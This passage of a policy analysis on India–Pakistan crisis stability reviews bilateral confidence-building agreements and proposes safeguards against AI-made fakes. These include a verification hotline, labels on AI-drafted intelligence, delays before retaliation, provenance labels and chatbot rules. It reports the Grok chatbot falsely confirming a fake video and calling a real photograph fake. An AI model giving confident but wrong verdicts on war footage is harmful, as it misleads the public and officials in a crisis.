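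The *Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* (PA-X peace agreements database) requires combat aircraft to stay at least 10 kilometres from the other country's airspace, or 5 kilometres if they operate from one of eight named bases near the border, including Lahore and Pathankot. If a plane strays across, its air force must investigate promptly and send the findings to the other air force's headquarters through diplomats. India's explanation for its jets' incursions in December 2008 was the kind of reply this rule calls for.

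The agreement's definition of combat aircraft includes fighters, bombers and armed helicopters, but not drones or missiles, both of which India and Pakistan relied on heavily in 2025. Still, one clause would have been useful in 2022. Under it, each side should promptly use the telephone line between the army headquarters to report matters of flight safety and urgent air operations. A stray missile flying at 40,000 feet, where airliners cruise, was surely a matter of flight safety. India could have argued that the clause covered only aircraft, but it had good reason to call even if it was not strictly obliged to.

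The signed text of the 2005 agreement on missile tests, *Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* (India's Ministry of External Affairs), requires a government to give at least three days' notice before a five-day period in which it plans a test. The launch site and the missile's path must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, and the target area at least 75 kilometres. A radar crew that sees an announced launch on the announced path has good reason not to treat it as an attack.

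The agreement would have mattered most in the stand-off of 2001–02. Pakistan responded to an Indian deployment in Rajasthan by testing three types of missile in quick succession, which alarmed India and Western governments. The Stimson Center found no such tests after the Mumbai attack of 2008 or the Balakot raid of 2019, but warned against crediting the agreement for this. On 3 May 2025, however, Pakistan tested an Abdali ballistic missile, four days before India's strikes.

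Compliance has been imperfect. In 2016 India tested a submarine-launched missile without telling Pakistan. The agreement applies to "land or sea launched, surface-to-surface" ballistic missiles, which leaves some room to argue about whether it covers a missile fired from underwater. Neither government has consistently announced tests of short-range missiles. But a version of the text held by PA-X provides for automatic renewal every five years, and the Daily Observer (2026), a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that the notices continue.

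The largest omission is cruise missiles, which Pakistan had first tested less than two months before the signing. A Pakistani diplomat told Arms Control Today that the limits reflected reservations on both sides and that the governments hoped to reach broader commitments later, but they have not done so.

The Stimson Center argues that a rule requiring notice of cruise missile tests would have left Pakistan better prepared for the stray BrahMos of 2022. This seems doubtful, because the missile was launched by accident during maintenance and India would have had no test to announce. If Pakistan had been used to receiving notices, an unannounced missile might have looked more like an attack. The stronger case for including cruise missiles is that radar crews could identify more of the launches they detect as tests.

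The 2007 agreement, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, was written for accidents. It requires immediate notice of a nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout across the border or start a nuclear war. The country that has the accident must also act to reduce the chance of misinterpretation. The agreement names the two hotlines as the means of communication.

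If the agreement was working in May 2025, India's government could have treated the lack of any notice from Pakistan as evidence against the forged letter about a radiation leak. But this evidence would have been weak, because a government embarrassed by a real leak might delay reporting it.

Unlike the agreement on missile tests, this one continues only if both governments agree to extend it. In *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension* (2017), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an extension to 2022. It is unclear whether the two governments have renewed it since. Without a renewal, it would have lapsed on 21 February 2022, sixteen days before the BrahMos flew into Pakistan.

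### Asking the other side about a suspected fake

None of these agreements gives officials a way to ask whether a particular video or recording is genuine. An article in South Asian Voices suggests that governments set up bilateral or multilateral watchdogs to find and flag AI-made content in real time. In a crisis, the most useful part of such a body might be a line for asking the other side whether a clip is genuine. For example, an Indian officer could send Pakistan the clip of its spokesman admitting the loss of two jets and ask whether he had said it.

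Governments sometimes lie when they deny an attack. In May 2025, Pakistan denied drone attacks that it had very probably made. How much a denial should count as evidence depends on the question, as some hypothetical figures illustrate.

A denial from Pakistan can be much stronger evidence that a video is fake than that an attack did not happen. Suppose an Indian leader thinks it equally likely that Pakistan did or did not launch drones last night. If Pakistan would deny a real launch 95 per cent of the time and would always deny a launch that had not happened, a denial lowers the probability of a launch only from 50 to about 49 per cent. Suppose he also thinks a video of a Pakistani spokesman is equally likely to be real or fake. If Pakistan would disown 5 per cent of its real statements and 99 per cent of fakes, a denial lowers the probability that the video is real from 50 to about 5 per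 cent.

Governments generally want people to believe their announcements, so they have a reason to be honest about which statements are theirs. They would have less reason to be honest about a leaked recording that embarrassed them. A hotline for checking reports should therefore be used to ask whether statements, letters and phone calls are forged, while claims about casualties and lost aircraft should be checked against other evidence.

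Secrecy is a harder problem, because a question can reveal what the side asking it has noticed and what worries it. Officials could also flood the line with trivial queries or mislead with false answers. A log of past answers would help, since each side could later check many of them against events.

The two governments have no such channel. South Asian Voices cites as a precedent the voluntary safeguards that President Joe Biden agreed with seven technology companies, but that agreement was not between adversaries. Indian and Pakistani fact-checkers could start smaller by sharing original footage with each other. They would not need a treaty, though they might be accused of helping the enemy.

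### Rules for intelligence inside governments

Readers of an analyst's report need to know whether it was drafted with AI. In the Chinese ship case, commanders learned that it had been only at the last minute. A useful label would identify which statements came from a model, which documents the model used and whether a person had read those documents. If the ship report had carried such a label from the start, commanders could have checked the claim about nuclear cargo before aircraft took off.

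A directive already requires American intelligence analysts to cite the sources of finished reports, so labelling the use of AI would extend a familiar practice. But once AI is used in nearly every report, officers will ignore a general warning, just as people ignore cookie notices on websites. Marking the specific inference that nobody has checked would be more useful. Armies seldom publish labelling rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether India or Pakistan has any.

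Analysts also need to know where a confirming report came from. A rule requiring two sources is of little use if both repeat the same broadcast, so each report should identify its earliest evidence, such as a particular radar track or intercepted call. Both sources must also support the same claim, which the public records and intercepts in the ship case apparently did not.

Intelligence agencies have good reason to resist this rule, because a leak can get an informant killed. They hide the identity of their sources even from each other, so two agencies may rely on the same man without knowing it. One solution is to let a single trusted reviewer see the sources behind both reports and tell everyone else only whether they match. The reviewer would be powerful and a target for spies, but without one, leaders could count the same informant twice.

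Governments usually promise human review as well. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but also that states had not defined which actions this covers. Some mean that a person must approve each step (a "human in the loop"), while others accept a person who watches the system and can intervene (a "human on the loop").

People approved the strike on the school in Minab, so human approval alone is not enough. Reviewers need a specific test that a target can fail. A rule against bombing a building without a recent picture might well have saved the school. Commanders would dislike such a rule, probably because it would slow a large campaign.

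Human control would also not stop a misled prime minister from retaliating for an attack that never happened, even if he made every decision without a machine. Wan recognises this gap and urges governments to look beyond nuclear command systems to the wider setting in which leaders decide.

#### Slowing the decision

A required delay before any conventional retaliation would give leaders time to get evidence. Pakistan's leaders chose to wait for daylight after the Balakot raid, and a standing rule could require the same delay unless attacks were continuing. Leaders could still move to shelters or scatter aircraft immediately. The rule might also help them politically, since they could tell an angry public that they were following procedure.

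The argument against waiting is that speed can be decisive. An enemy who knows that Pakistan will wait until morning can plan to finish its attack by dawn. Aircraft destroyed on a runway cannot retaliate, and Pakistan reportedly planned in 2008 to hit back immediately after any Indian strike. Su and colleagues think states will keep adding AI to their nuclear forces in the hope of strategic advantage. They warn that a state that fears losing its deterrent might adopt "launch on warning", firing its missiles before the enemy's have landed.

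Waiting to check a report is less risky for a state whose weapons would survive a first strike. Pakistan has less territory than India in which to hide its weapons, so a long delay would seem riskier there. Both countries could still adopt a delay for conventional strikes on distant targets, where a few hours seldom decide the outcome, and they could keep its length secret.

Software that detects an attack sooner would help only if a military used the extra minutes to check the warning instead of firing earlier.

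### Chatbots, labels and newsrooms

Technology companies could also have their chatbots decline to say whether a war photo or video is real until a journalist or fact-checker has established where and when it was taken. In the meantime, the chatbot could show the user the earliest copy it has found. This would have prevented both Grok's false confirmations of the fake airport video and its dismissal of the genuine photograph from Gaza.

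Such a rule would also have removed Grok's correct answers about the airport video, which outnumbered the wrong ones. Some users would take a refusal as a hint that the footage was fake, and others would switch to a chatbot that answered. Grok still seldom declined to judge a post in early 2026, so its practice was far from what the rule would require.

Provenance labels show how a file was made and altered. Under the C2PA standard, which several large technology and media companies support, a camera or editing program attaches this history to the file as a signed record. Changing the file later without a proper record breaks the signature. Because the record can include the date, a label could expose old footage with a new caption.

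Most footage from a South Asian crisis would have no provenance label. Many phones do not create one, and taking a screenshot or uploading the file to a messaging service often removes it. A forger can therefore pass off a fake as an ordinary unlabelled video. If people began to treat missing labels as proof of fakery, they would also reject genuine footage, such as a villager's video of real damage filmed on an old phone. It is safer to treat a label as evidence that a picture is authentic than to treat a missing label as evidence that it is fake.

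Human fact-checkers can work without labels. In May 2025, Indian sites such as Alt News and BOOM, along with Germany's DW, checked claims against satellite images and earlier copies of videos. This work is slow and sometimes dangerous, and South Asian Voices reports that Alt News faced defamation lawsuits and harassment. Chatbots also draw on fact-checks as evidence, so they would have less to use if a lawsuit bankrupted a fact-checking site.

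The same article recommends fact-checking in regional languages, media lessons in schools, and funds that would make news outlets less dependent on the state and on advertisers. These might help over several years, but would do little for a newsroom that has to decide overnight whether to air a report. A channel can protect itself more directly by requiring someone to establish where a video was filmed before it airs. A call to one reporter in Karachi should have been enough to check the reports about the city's port.

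During the crisis, India's Home Ministry advised television channels that dramatising the conflict could make citizens less responsive to real emergencies. An advisory avoids censorship, but it is ineffective when a channel's rivals gain viewers by ignoring it.

Both governments went further and blocked accounts and channels. Blocking can stop a dangerous rumour, and officials can fairly argue that they cannot wait for a court while a false atrocity story spreads. But South Asian Voices describes how censorship left people dependent on partisan domestic outlets, with fewer voices to contradict those outlets. India temporarily blocked The Wire over a report of a kind of loss that India very probably had suffered. A government that blocks a true report makes the same mistake as a chatbot that calls a real photograph fake, but the block affects a whole country.

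A narrower rule would let governments remove specific false claims, publish the reason and leave the rest of the outlet's content online. The South Asian Voices article recommends transparent rules because officials could otherwise use measures against disinformation to silence critics.

### International proposals

In SIPRI's January 2026 recommendations, Wan calls on nuclear-armed states to explain what they consider destabilising, map the ways a crisis could spread between fields such as cyberspace and conventional war, and test those scenarios in exercises. He also wants them to update old crisis agreements and involve technology companies. These are mostly proposals for talks, and Wan accepts that binding limits on new weapons are unlikely while governments compete for an advantage.

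Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the AI features they find most dangerous and set small goals they could reach soon. They name the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) as a place to do this. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, fewer than half of the governments present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were among those that did not. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but its resolutions are only recommendations.

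The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had even less authority over India and Pakistan, which have never signed the treaty and are not bound by its members' decisions. Wan had described the conference beforehand as a pivotal opportunity to discuss these dangers.

Wan's example of Norway and Russia is more useful to India and Pakistan. In 2021, despite poor relations, Norway and Russia revised an old agreement on naval incidents to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles and a larger area. India and Pakistan could likewise revise their 1991 airspace agreement to cover drones, or add cruise missiles to their 2005 agreement, which already calls for yearly consultations where they can consider amendments. But when the Stimson Center reviewed the measures in 2024, Indian and Pakistani experts had not held nuclear talks since December 2012.
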